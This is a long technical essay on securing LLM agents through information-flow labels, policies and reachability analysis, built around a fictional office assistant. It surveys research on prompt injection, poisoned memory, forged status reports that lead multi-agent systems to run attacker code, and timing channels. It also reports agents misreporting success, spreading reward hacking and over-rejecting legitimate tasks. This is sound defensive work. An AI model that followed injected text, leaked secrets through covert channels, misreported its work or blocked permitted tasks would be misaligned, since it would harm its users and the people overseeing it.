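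According to *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015), the exception for programs that stop allows a leak of one bit if the observer sees only the beginning and end of a run, and this bit includes stops caused by the monitor itself. More can leak if outputs appear during the run. For example, a program could post the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and get stuck when it reaches the balance in thousands of euros. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that such leaks are in theory unlimited, even in a single run.

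LLMbda's theorem compares final results, whereas a real mail tool sends messages while the program is still running. A deployer could bring the system closer to what the theorem covers by holding all outgoing messages until the program ends. But each new request starts a new run, so anyone who can trigger many runs and see which ones fail may learn one bit of secret information from each.

### The banking tests

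Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planner writes a program and may retry if the program fails, but these practice attempts run on invented data with tools that have no effect. The real data therefore cannot influence the retries, as it could in CaMeL's outer loop. After practice, the planner writes a final program for the real account.

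The tests combined 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, three repetitions and three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. Without attacks, it completed 75 per cent of task runs with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen3.7-plus, and 65 per cent with MiMo-v2.5. The researchers also ran two of the models with CaMeL. The differences between Randori's completion rates without attacks and those of CaMeL without policy checks were well within the margins of error. Under attack with MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 60 per cent of task runs and CaMeL without policy checks completed 72 per cent, a difference at the edge of the margins of error.

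Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on. The comparison favours Randori because its tools enforce looser policies. Randori's planner is also allowed to endorse data, or deliberately treat untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75 to 63 per cent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65 to 54 per cent with MiMo-v2.5.

The benchmark's security figure cannot show that the proof made Randori safer. Separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop the attacks used in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other 423 runs, Randori resisted 421 attacks, and CaMeL resisted nearly as large a share without policy checks. The leaks that the researchers found in CaMeL are better evidence that the proof made Randori safer, but no attack in the benchmark exploited them.

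Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, in the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the planner's program endorsed the details and paid. This is consistent with the theorem, which permits endorsement to weaken integrity and guarantees only that endorsement cannot leak secrets. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so does every honest request to pay a bill from a file. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to judge whether the bill was genuine, which labels don't record. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

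### From a sound monitor to a secure system

A supplier of such software might tell Ruth's firm that the monitor is proved sound, so the system is secure. The full argument needs several more premises:

1. The labels on data entering the system are correct.
2. The monitor tracks every flow of information.
3. The policy forbids every flow that would do harm.
4. Each tool reads, changes and sends only what its description declares.
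5. By the theorem, the monitor never allows a flow that the policy forbids.
6. Therefore no flow of information in the system does harm.

Lean can check the fifth premise, but the others concern the firm, its tools and the outside world. Goguen and Meseguer had already described four stages in securing a system: finding out what its users need, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and verifying the model. They considered only the verification purely mathematical.

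### Labels at the source

A noninterference theorem holds for any labelling, including a wrong one. For example, two research teams labelled the same simulated bank differently. Costa and colleagues treated transaction subject lines as untrusted. In the published list of Randori's tools, only file contents are labelled untrusted, and LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. If the list is complete, the theorem would still hold even though an instruction in a subject line would count as trusted.

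One argument for the premise is that outside data enters through a limited number of tools, and a reviewer can inspect the labelling code for each. That is far easier than predicting how a model will react to every possible email. A cautious firm can also start by labelling everything untrusted and readable only by Ruth, then relax individual labels when it has a reason. Costa and colleagues mention the option of labelling a document trusted after an injection detector has passed it. Security would then depend on the detector's error rate, and they warn against diluting the guarantee too far in this way.

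### Flows outside the monitor

CaMeL's retry loop shows how the second premise can fail unnoticed. LLMbda brings the loop inside the language, but some code always remains outside. An unverified function sends Randori's prompts over the network, and a layer of Python connects the agent to the benchmark. The proof that links the interpreter to the theorem also assumes that each answer is a fresh random draw depending only on the current conversation. If a model provider's service stored a quarantined conversation and used it in another one, information would flow between them without a label.

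A proof at least reduces the amount of code that needs this kind of scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues reduce it differently, by relying on the Haskell compiler and an established library for tracking labels. These tools have been used far more than a new interpreter has, but Garby and colleagues point out that no machine-checked theorem covers the resulting agent as a whole.

Designers also face pressure to track flows less strictly inside the monitor, because giving a model's whole output the label of its whole context blocks so much work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. These estimates could make an assistant more useful, but they cannot support a theorem that rules out every flow unless somebody proves an upper limit on their error.

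Timing is harder to cover in a proof. Suppose the assistant answers a supplier's question within two seconds if the contract has no penalty clause, but takes ten if there is one, because it then consults a second document. The supplier can learn about the clause from the delay even if both answers are identical. Encryption hides the text of a network message but not its length, which can also reveal a secret. Costa and colleagues explicitly leave timing and packet length out of their model, and LLMbda's theorem does not cover how long a program takes to reach its result.

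A deployer can send replies at fixed times and pad them to a standard length, but this slows answers and increases traffic. Many firms will reasonably decide that a supplier timing their emails is a smaller danger than a stranger asking for the contract. But a compromised component could deliberately vary the delay before each reply to send a secret one bit at a time, so these channels can do harm even though they are slow.

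### Policies that allow the harm

Randori's payment tools show that a system can perfectly enforce an inadequate policy. The tool for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, while the tool for scheduled payments requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. As described, the second policy would allow a scheduled payment of the right sum to an account number taken from a stranger's file, and the theorem would not reveal this flaw. The researchers call these policies a deliberate simplification for a proof of concept, and a firm would presumably fix them.

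The risk grows when every tool has its own hand-written rule. *SPA* observes that such rules can express more than a comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete. Rules about individual flows also cannot prevent every harm. Goguen and Meseguer exclude cases in which a user infers forbidden information from several permitted pieces. If Helga may know both the total that Ruth's firm spends on a part and what it pays her own company, she can subtract the second figure from the first to learn what her competitors receive.

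Still, an auditor can criticize a written policy directly, which isn't possible with a model's habits. The auditor can spot the missing condition on scheduled payments by reading one line, and adding that condition protects against any plan that exploits the omission, whichever model writes it.

This advantage shrinks if the policy depends on a model's judgment. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) states a confidentiality theorem for a system in which a separate model call decides whether a proposed output is unrelated to the protected records and therefore safe to release. That call receives only the records and the output, which removes many opportunities for manipulation, but a wrong approval still releases a secret. *Agent libOS* (2026), software for running agents under capability control, uses such classifiers only to block an action or refer it to somebody else. A classifier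 error there can let a leak through, but it cannot permit an action that the other checks would refuse.

### Tools with undeclared effects

In Costa and colleagues' model, each tool comes with a list of the stored items it may read and a list of those it may change. The labels on its results are reliable only if both lists are complete. Suppose the list of changes for Ruth's calendar tool includes only her calendar, but the tool also emails an invitation to every participant. If the description of a meeting with Helga quotes the contract, the tool sends that quotation out of the firm. The monitor would have checked whether the text may enter Ruth's calendar, but not whether Helga may read it.

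Randori avoids the problem in its tests because its tools are LLMbda programs that act on a simulated bank. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation because real tools and data sources lie outside the language.

Capabilities can enforce part of the description for tools that the firm runs itself. A calendar tool without a handle for sending mail cannot send invitations, even if its code tries to. If another company runs the tool, it is safer to treat every call as a disclosure to that company and check the labels before sending any data. *Agent libOS* keeps a registry of trusted recipients for this purpose, but states that it does not control what a recipient does after delivery. Once an outside translation service has the contract, the labels in Ruth's assistant cannot stop the service from passing it on.

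## What a compromised component can still influence

A component can behave differently from how it is described. An outside service may pass on the contract, a mail-reading model may repeat a stranger's instruction, a notes store may hold a false entry, and somebody may have tampered with the planner. Ruth's firm cannot rule out any of these, so it needs to know beforehand how far the damage from each component could spread. A diagram of the system can show this without anyone guessing the wording of an attack.

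### Following the arrows

Each component is a node in the diagram, and an arrow runs from A to B if A may write anything that B later takes in, including messages, tool results, stored notes, file names and error reports. To find what a compromised component can reach, a program starts a list with that component, adds every component that an arrow leads to from one already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Programmers call this reachability analysis, and Alhindi's team-wide version of the Rule of Two relies on it.

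Arrows can also appear while the system runs, since Ruth's planner creates handles on demand. The take-grant model, an older method from access control, covers this case. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) explains that the model's arrows stand for access rights, and that two special rights let a component take rights from another or grant its own. The analysis determines whether a component could ever obtain a right it lacks now. According to *Trust Brokerage Systems for the Internet*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder proved that a program can find a path to such a right in time proportional to the size of the graph.

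Influence is harder to trace through a model than through ordinary code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) points out that standard code analysis tools cannot follow data through a call to a model, because no source code shows how the prompt affects the answer. The safe assumption, which also underlies context labels, is that anything a model reads may affect anything it writes. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph from an agent program and searches it for paths by which text in a prompt could reach the arguments of a privileged tool.

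Other systems record how information passes between components during a run. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks an agent to read a new text message, and the recorded path leads from that agent to a second one that manages settings, which then tries to uninstall an app. Such a record includes only the flows that occurred, so it is more useful for limiting damage than for planning. *Airlock* (2026) tracks which outputs fed into which tasks, so that after an alert it can hold back the affected work and leave the rest running.

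Ruth's firm can't learn much from a list of reachable components alone. In the assistant as first described, the mail-reading model writes to the planner, which writes to everything else, so the mail-reading model can reach every component within two steps. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that an attack's impact also depends on what authority it can reach. The firm can learn more by asking, for each consequential action at the end of a path, exactly what the compromised component could control about that action.

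A compromised component might choose the action, for example by making the planner send an email Ruth never asked for. It might choose the arguments of an action she did ask for, such as the recipient, account number or date. Or it might corrupt the content while the plan stays correct, such as when the assistant delivers a false summary to the right person.

Each safeguard blocks some kinds of influence and leaves others. Hiding text in a variable stops it from affecting which action is chosen, but the text can still end up in an argument or in the content. A policy that requires a trusted recipient protects only the recipient argument. A restricted format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, limits a component to the values the format allows, but the component can still pick the wrong one. The table applies this to an assistant with hidden variables, labels and policy checks.

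| Compromised part | Choice of action | Choice of arguments | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading model | Only where the planner reads its yes-or-no answers | Values taken from mail, if the policy accepts them | Every summary |
| Web-research agent | Its own page requests, and the planner's reaction to its status | Values taken from its report, if the policy accepts them | Its reports, including what they omit |
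| False entry in the notes store | None, if later planners cannot read it | Stored values, if the policy accepts them | Anything based on the note |
| Tool with false labels | Any action allowed in a trusted context | Any value allowed in a trusted context | Anything based on its output |
| Planner | Any call that the policy permits | Any value that the policy permits | Everything it writes |

### How often influence gets through

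An arrow shows that influence is possible but not how likely it is. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded on 14 routes through a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each route and tried them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. Instructions planted in retrieved documents succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts, instructions in another agent's output in 36 per cent, and attempts by a user to redirect the task in 16 per cent. The overall success rate was 31.2 per cent, which four defences together reduced to 4.2 per cent.

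The ranking of the routes is more informative than the rates. All three models date from 2024, and the paper gives the highest rate among them for each route, which overstates the risk from any one model. Using fixed attack texts understates the risk, because a real attacker could adapt. Some of the totals are also inconsistent. The figure with all defences should be about 3.2 per cent according to the paper's own category rates, and the orchestrator (the agent that coordinates the others) is listed as a target on nine routes in the table but eight in the text.

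In one of the four defences, Paul and Nandy attached a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message, and injection between agents fell from 31 to 2.8 per cent. This result makes the defence look better than it should, because a correctly signed message can still carry an outsider's instruction. Unless the record of origin caused the drop, its size suggests that most of the test messages had no valid signature.

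In a longer task, a later agent may also catch the problem. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, built 975 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Paired tasks had the same goal, agents and tools, and differed only in one thing that a misbehaving participant controlled, such as its description of its own abilities. The immediate deception often worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Depending on the condition, between 7.1 and 100 per cent of these successful deceptions went on to cause harm in the task. Reachability analysis therefore overstates the danger in many cases, but the results vary too much for a firm to rely on a later agent catching the problem.

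### The mail-reading model

Suppose a stranger's email gives its author complete control over what the mail-reading model writes. With hidden variables, the stranger still cannot add a step to the plan, except when a request depends on the model's answer. For example, when the request is to create a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting, the stranger can cause or prevent the event, and can also choose its time and participants unless a policy restricts those arguments.

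Content is much harder to protect. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to send Oskar, who works in the warehouse, a summary of three emails that the senders had already copied him on. In one, Helga writes that a shipment of bearings will be three weeks late. Another contains an injected instruction that causes the model summarising the emails to write that every delivery is on schedule. The assistant sends the summary, and Oskar books a crew for a lorry that doesn't come. This happens even though the plan and the recipient are right, the label correctly marks the summary as untrusted, and the policy allows Oskar to have it.

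The diagram should therefore include the people who act on what the assistant tells them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise draws a trust boundary between a finished report and its readers, because a person or another agent may treat the report as a conclusion. A policy check cannot determine whether a summary is accurate, but ordinary code can add a line to the email saying that the summary comes from unverified messages, with links to the originals. Oskar may not click on the links, but he could use them to check the summary before an expensive decision.

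The mail-reading model also has an arrow to the shared notes store. It doesn't need this arrow to summarise mail, so the firm can remove the permission. Unneeded arrows like this are easier to spot in a diagram than in a list of permissions.

### The web-research agent and its status reports

The web-research agent has more freedom because it decides which page to open next. *Security of Deep Research Agents* treats this choice as a separate boundary, since pages the agent has already read affect its later searches. The narrow handle limits where the agent can go, but doesn't ensure that it looks everywhere it should. For example, a page on the site of Helga's company could cause the agent to stop before it opens the public recall register. The agent would then accurately report that it had found no recalls, even if the register lists some.

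Besides the data it was asked to fetch, the agent sends the planner reports of whether it has finished, what went wrong and what it needs. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call these reports metadata. Orchestrators use metadata to decide which agent should act next, which lets them recover from errors but also gives an attacker a way to influence that decision.

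The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They covered five ways of coordinating the agents and four models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each combination of settings ten times. In each trial, a user asked the system to open a file or web page containing text that imitated a status report. The agent that read the text passed it on as the outcome of its own work, and the attack succeeded if the system then tried to run the attacker's code. A modified code-running agent recorded the attempt instead of carrying it out.

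In trials with web pages, the attack succeeded on average 45 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on how the system coordinated its agents, and 100 per cent of the time for one combination of coordination method and model. Three known prompt-injection templates almost never worked in the same systems. GPT-4o never complied when a user directly asked for the harmful action, yet systems built on it carried out the action in 58 to 90 per cent of the web trials. The model evidently failed to detect the danger when the request appeared to be the next step in fixing an error.

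One agent's caution did not protect the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. The attack also worked in 58 per cent of web trials when the agents took turns in a fixed order. No orchestrator chose the next agent in these trials, but each agent could see part of what the others had done, so one agent could still influence another through the shared history.

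The comparison with ordinary injections makes this good evidence that status messages need protection. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the models date from 2024 and the researchers did not test the systems with added defences. The published averages are also rough, since averaging the per-model rates in the same table gives somewhat higher figures, from just under 50 to 77 per cent.

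A firm can close most of this route by giving the planner a status code from a short list, such as "done", "not found" or "timed out", and keeping the full error message in a variable. A compromised agent can still report a failure that did not occur, so the developer should check what the planner is likely to do after each code. If "not found" leads it to create a handle for more websites, an attacker can get wider access by reporting that code. *SPA* avoids the problem by ending the request whenever a step fails, without telling the planner why, but then the planner cannot recover from harmless errors.

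### The notes store as a delayed write

A component that saves a note is in effect sending a message to whichever component reads it later. A diagram of a single request can omit this message because the two components may run on different days. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details, which include an attacker's account number and an injected instruction. Nothing happens until Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

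The stored invoice can do harm in two ways. If Tuesday's planner reads it, the instruction may change the plan, which *SPA* calls a delayed planning attack. In a delayed execution attack, the planner doesn't read the invoice but the payment tool receives the account number, so the money goes to the attacker even though the plan is correct.

*SPA* stores every result as a value, a label and a description. Later planners see only the description, which gives the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner that requested the result writes the explanatory parts before any tool runs, so the invoice cannot affect them. When a new plan uses the stored value, the code restores its original label. A payment tool that requires a trusted account number will then refuse the one from the invoice.

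Many agents instead search their memory automatically. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a retrieval step selects the entries that best match the current question and adds them to the next prompt. Whoever writes a note can therefore also affect how often it is retrieved, for instance by wording it like a question Ruth often asks. Labels that name the writers also help with the clean-up, because an administrator who learns about the stranger's email can search for every note the stranger might have influenced.

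To test storage across requests, *SPA* converted AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests needed results from earlier ones. With GPT-5.4 nano as the model, the planner retrieved the right stored result in 95.4 per cent of the cases where one was available, and in 89.9 per cent with label checks switched on, so descriptions alone were usually enough. But the checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent, mostly because plans used data from untrusted tools in actions that required trusted data.

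The test provides much less evidence about security. Out of 949 attacks, about 0.6 per cent (six) succeeded when later planners could read the stored values, 0.3 per cent when they saw only descriptions, and 0.2 per cent (two) with label checks as well. In both of those last two runs, the checks had already rejected the plan, so the successes came from the benchmark's scoring. *SPA* acknowledges that the attack texts were a weak test of delayed attacks, since they were mainly written for immediate effect. The case for the design depends on how it handles labels rather than on the difference between these success rates.

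Shared records can spread bad conduct without any injected instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94 per cent of coding agents cheated on a faulty test after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which fraudulent proofs spread through a library that automatically saved every accepted proof. Integrity labels would not normally prevent this, because they record who wrote an entry, and here the writers were trusted teammates.

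### A tool with false labels

Some tools attach labels to their own results. If a compromised tool marks a stranger's text as trusted and public, the code doesn't hide the text, and the planner reads it. The planner's context still counts as trusted, so the trusted-context policy allows any action the text leads the planner to take. A developer can find the effect in the diagram by removing every safeguard that depends on the tool's labels and following the arrows again. The result is often close to an assistant with no label checks.

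A document search that falsely labels the supply contract as public exposes it just as omitting the label would. A tool can also label harmless results as secret or untrusted, and the assistant will then refuse work it should do.

The code can prevent the dangerous errors by combining the tool's claim with a label that the developer has chosen for the tool:

ℓ_result = ℓ_inputs ⊔ ℓ_developer ⊔ ℓ_claimed

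The tool can then make its result more restricted than the developer expected, but never less. If the developer's label for the document search allows only Ruth to read the results, the tool's claim that everyone may read them has no effect. *SPA* uses a similar rule but doesn't use a claim from the tool. It combines the labels of the inputs with a minimum chosen by whoever deploys the system, and assumes that a compromised tool may return anything.

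Tools can also influence the planner through their names and descriptions, which the planner reads before it chooses one. Paul and Nandy found that instructions planted there succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts. *SPA* tried to remove this influence by having the planner work with tools that a model had invented from the user's request, and then matching those to real tools. About three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage. Without attacks or label checks, the share of completed single-request tasks fell from 53.0 to 14.1 per cent. Better models may do better at matching, but for now it is more practical for a person to review the descriptions and lock them so that a tool's supplier cannot change them.

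A tool's statement can be false even when its label is correct. In tests by Liu and colleagues, participants could claim approvals that they had no right to give. This risk grows when participants belong to other firms with their own interests. The researchers added a guard that compared each message with the sender's role and the current task before another agent relied on it. In finance tasks with the model MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced the success rate of the immediate deception from 86.1 to 53.8 per cent and the rate of harm in the task from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent, which is still far too high for a payment system.

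### The planner

The planner can influence every other component, so whether the safeguards help depends on how it was compromised. If an email misled it, the trusted-context policy still blocks consequential actions. If someone tampered with the model, or training left it with a harmful habit, its context may contain only Ruth's request, in which case the policy permits every action.

If the planner is compromised, only rules that apply even in a trusted context still help. The permitted-readers policy would stop the planner from sending a contract to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams channels would not help, because a trusted context is enough to satisfy it. A firm that wants protection against its own planner must require every recipient to be a permitted reader, whatever the context, and set separate limits on arguments such as payees and amounts.

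*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes this pessimistic assumption and treats the agent itself as the adversary. The agent chooses every tool call and writes every explanation, and it may retry, split one action into several or replace the arguments after a person has approved them. If Ruth's planner writes the approval request, it can describe a payment to a stranger as a routine invoice. Ordinary code should therefore show her the actual recipient and amount, and her approval should be valid only for that exact call.

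A compromised component can split a large payment into smaller ones, and twenty payments of €900 all pass a limit of €1,000 per payment. Preventing this requires limits that cover a period of time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats the planner, its sub-agents and its tool servers as possible adversaries, but assumes that the service that issues credentials and the resources that enforce them can be trusted. It aims to limit how much extra access an agent can have over any period, however the agent behaves.

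In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested an independent check against a component that was certain to fail. In their pipeline, a supervisor passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and finally to an executor that could change a database of email records. For one attack, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the key for signing them. They ran each of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times. The executor carried out every unsafe task without the check and none with it, although the validator approved them all.

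The check required a signed approval for the particular task and used a policy to compare the proposed action with a list of permitted ones. In separate tests, the policy stopped everything, but the signature stopped nothing because the compromised validator could produce valid signatures. This casts further doubt on the large effect that Paul and Nandy attributed to signed messages.

The result of zero unsafe actions is less impressive than it sounds, because the main policy used the same list of safe and unsafe tasks that the researchers used for scoring. The test therefore only showed that the code enforced the policy. The researchers also saw no unsafe actions with a handwritten policy that did not have access to the list, but they wrote both that policy and the tasks. In an office, the difficult part is writing a policy that matches what people want. The experiment does show that the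 executor can be safe while the validator is completely compromised, provided that the policy is right.

In a second attack in the same study, the researchers planted a false approval in a document. The validator, running on a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, treated it as suspicious and unexpectedly rejected many legitimate tasks as well. It rejected 59 per cent of them without the check and 49 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error. No unsafe action occurred in either case, but an outsider could still stop about half of the legitimate work by planting an unconvincing false approval, and a check that only blocks actions cannot prevent that. A filter that removed such claims before the validator read them reduced wrongful rejections to 7.4 per cent. The validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped all of them.

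Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separately measured how often a model requests a forbidden action and how often the action takes place. They gave models tasks such as reimbursing an expense, along with an invalid proof of approval. Nemotron 3 Super requested the forbidden action in 52.1 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool checked each proof with ordinary code and carried out none of the requests.

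That last result follows from the design, since the tool was programmed to reject invalid proofs, and testing it on 48 artificial tasks adds little to what the code already shows. The main finding is the request rates, which show that two systems with the same record of harm can differ greatly in how much they depend on the check, so a single unprotected tool would do far more damage in one than in the other. But high rates need not mean that a model ignored its instructions, because a model cannot verify a signature by reading a description of it.

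A valid proof can also support a false claim. If the person or component that signs approvals is compromised, the tool will accept the approval, because it checks who signed and not whether the expense was genuine. Zhu and colleagues express the protection against this as a number. Let 𝒬 be the collection of groups whose joint signatures authorise an action. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

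κ = min |Q|, taken over all Q in 𝒬

The number of signatures a proof requires, κ, is 1 if a single signature is enough and 2 if any two of three signers must agree. If the signers are independent and honest ones do not sign false claims, an attacker has to compromise at least κ of them to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. Two models that read the same poisoned note are not independent and may both sign, so for Ruth's payments the second signer should be a person or a program that consults the original order. Requiring more signatures can also make a model less likely to act. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude carried out the protected action in only 0.8 per cent of the cases in which it was justified.

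Even under a good policy, a compromised planner can cancel Ruth's meetings, give Mei false values for figures she is entitled to receive, and signal a secret through its choice of permitted actions. It can also do nothing and tell Ruth that the work is finished. The code that runs the tools records which emails were sent, so it should show Ruth that list instead of leaving the report to the planner.

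## Label creep and the safe lowering of labels

The policy checks that contain a compromised planner also restrict an uncompromised one. A join never removes a restriction, so a context label can only stay the same or become stricter as the planner reads. Label creep is this steady rise of labels as data mixes, until the checks block useful actions.

### An ordinary morning

Suppose Ruth's assistant enforces the trusted-context and permitted-readers policies, and nobody is attacking it. In one conversation, the planner opens three items.

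| What the planner reads | Permitted readers of its context | Integrity | What the code now blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | everyone | trusted | nothing |
| Demand forecast | Ruth, Mei, Oskar | trusted | web searches, mail to Daniel or to suppliers |
| Supply contract | Ruth, Mei | trusted | mail to Oskar as well |
| Email from Helga | Ruth | untrusted | all mail and every calendar booking |

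Ruth then asks the assistant to tell Oskar that Thursday's meeting has moved to another room. Nothing in that message comes from the three documents, but the code cannot verify this, so it blocks the message. Starting a new conversation would reset the label, but the planner would lose everything it had read. Any note that the planner saved after reading the three documents also keeps its label in the notes store, so reading one in the new conversation can bring the restrictions back.

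*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for controlling agents, proves that a context label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. For a firm of 200 people with two trust levels, the limit is 201. Ruth's planner could write to nobody after only three steps. The paper also proves that once a label blocks a message, no further reading can unblock it.

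### How the shape of a team spreads labels

Some label creep depends on how the components connect. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated labels spreading through teams of agents with different tools. Each task had up to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. A random selection of the calls brought in sensitive data. An agent was labelled sensitive for the rest of the task if it made such a call, received the result or merely passed it on.

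The researchers measured the loss as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran on an agent that was already sensitive. A team's excess loss is the difference between its loss and that of an ideal team, which has direct links exactly where the task needs them. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which an orchestrator relays everything, about 4 for a hierarchy and about 3 for a ring. A full mesh, which links every agent to every other, matched the ideal. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) reached −0.96.

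Nine small networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the office assistant illustrates the mechanism. Its network is a star with the planner at the centre. Suppose the planner passes the contract from the document search to an agent that drafts a letter. The contract is now in the planner's context, so everything the planner sends afterwards has the contract's label, even a harmless question for the web-research agent. If the document search sent the contract directly to the drafting agent, the planner's label would not change.

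Each direct link is another place where the code must check labels, and another route from a compromised component to the others. A full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents need 10 and 20 agents need 190, while a star needs one link per agent. Adding agents reduced the loss, since each has its own context, but the number of links grew with the square of the number of agents in the networks that gained most. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network can approach the mesh's performance with 70 per cent fewer links. In their five-agent test, however, the network generated at that setting had 70 per cent of all possible links, which is only 30 per cent fewer than the mesh.

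When the researchers assigned the sensitive calls to a few agents instead of spreading them at random, the loss fell in every type of network. Ruth's firm could let one finance agent handle contracts, forecasts and payments, and give the agent that books rooms no access to them.

No language model took part in the simulation, and nothing in it could lower a label or hide data. The figures for the star therefore probably overstate the problem for a planner that uses variables, because such a planner can pass on a result without reading it, as if by a direct link. The measure also counts all calls made under a sensitive label, not just those a policy would block. But rearranging the agents can only reduce label creep, not eliminate it, because even the ideal network had losses. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the loss was already 20 per cent or more.

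### Counting only the sources that mattered

The tracking loop assumes that everything in a model's context shaped its answer. If the code could tell which documents were needed, it could join only their labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents in its context.
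2. For each less restrictive label, the code selects the documents that this label covers and calculates how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from those alone.
3. If the answer remains nearly as likely, the code adopts the less restrictive label.
4. The model answers again from the selected documents only, and the code discards the first answer.

"Nearly as likely" has a precise meaning. Let C be all the documents, C′ the selected ones and y the answer. The condition is

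U(y, C) − U(y, C′) ≤ λ

where U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

Suppose Ruth asks when the bearings will arrive, and the context holds a note from Daniel and an email from a stranger, both giving 3 March. The note alone supports the answer, so the model answers again without the email, and the new answer is trusted.

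The estimate in step 2 can be wrong, and an attacker can manipulate it. Step 4 still keeps the label correct, because the model that writes the final answer never sees the excluded documents. A wrong estimate can affect the quality of the final answer, which may differ from the first one if the code dropped a document that mattered.

A small flow of information remains because the excluded documents help determine whether the code adopts the less restrictive label. If a public answer appears only when the secret documents made no difference, an outsider who receives one learns something about those documents. The guarantee doesn't cover this implicit flow because it applies only to the content of the answer.

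Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 models from 2023. They used 20 hand-written agent conversations where a better label was possible, and the method found a better label in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the models which documents they had used worked in 9 and 16 conversations respectively, but without step 4 a false reply could make the label wrong. On pairs of news articles, the method with the smaller model improved 57 per cent of the labels that could be improved, but 23 per cent of these improvements left out an article that the correct answer required.

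The method needs additional model calls. Two levels of trust require few, but 14 documents with 14 unrelated labels have 16,384 possible combinations. A stranger can also add distracting text that prevents the label from improving, so the assistant stays safe but becomes less useful. Finally, the method treats an untrusted claim as trusted if a trusted source repeats it, which is useful if Daniel has checked the delivery date but dangerous if he pasted it from the stranger's email.

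### Tracing influence after the run

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to trace influence itself. Their program, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after the run and keeps track of sources even when data passes through a memory store. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for a marker it planted in the source, and for wording or meaning similar to the source's. If it finds none of these, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text.

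In 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow, NeuroTaint found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 misses, repeated rewording or storage had weakened the trace of the source. In the other three, the source had affected the agent's choice of action but left little trace in the call. The test for such cases is the least certain part of the method because it relies on a model's answer to a hypothetical question and the model's estimate of its own confidence.

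Cai and colleagues report much lower accuracy for a baseline modelled on FIDES, the planner that hides restricted data in variables, than for NeuroTaint. They describe the baseline as looking for known paths between tools. Costa and colleagues' tracking loop would catch all the flows within a conversation but also raise many false alarms. The comparison therefore shows that NeuroTaint is more selective than label tracking, but not that it is safer.

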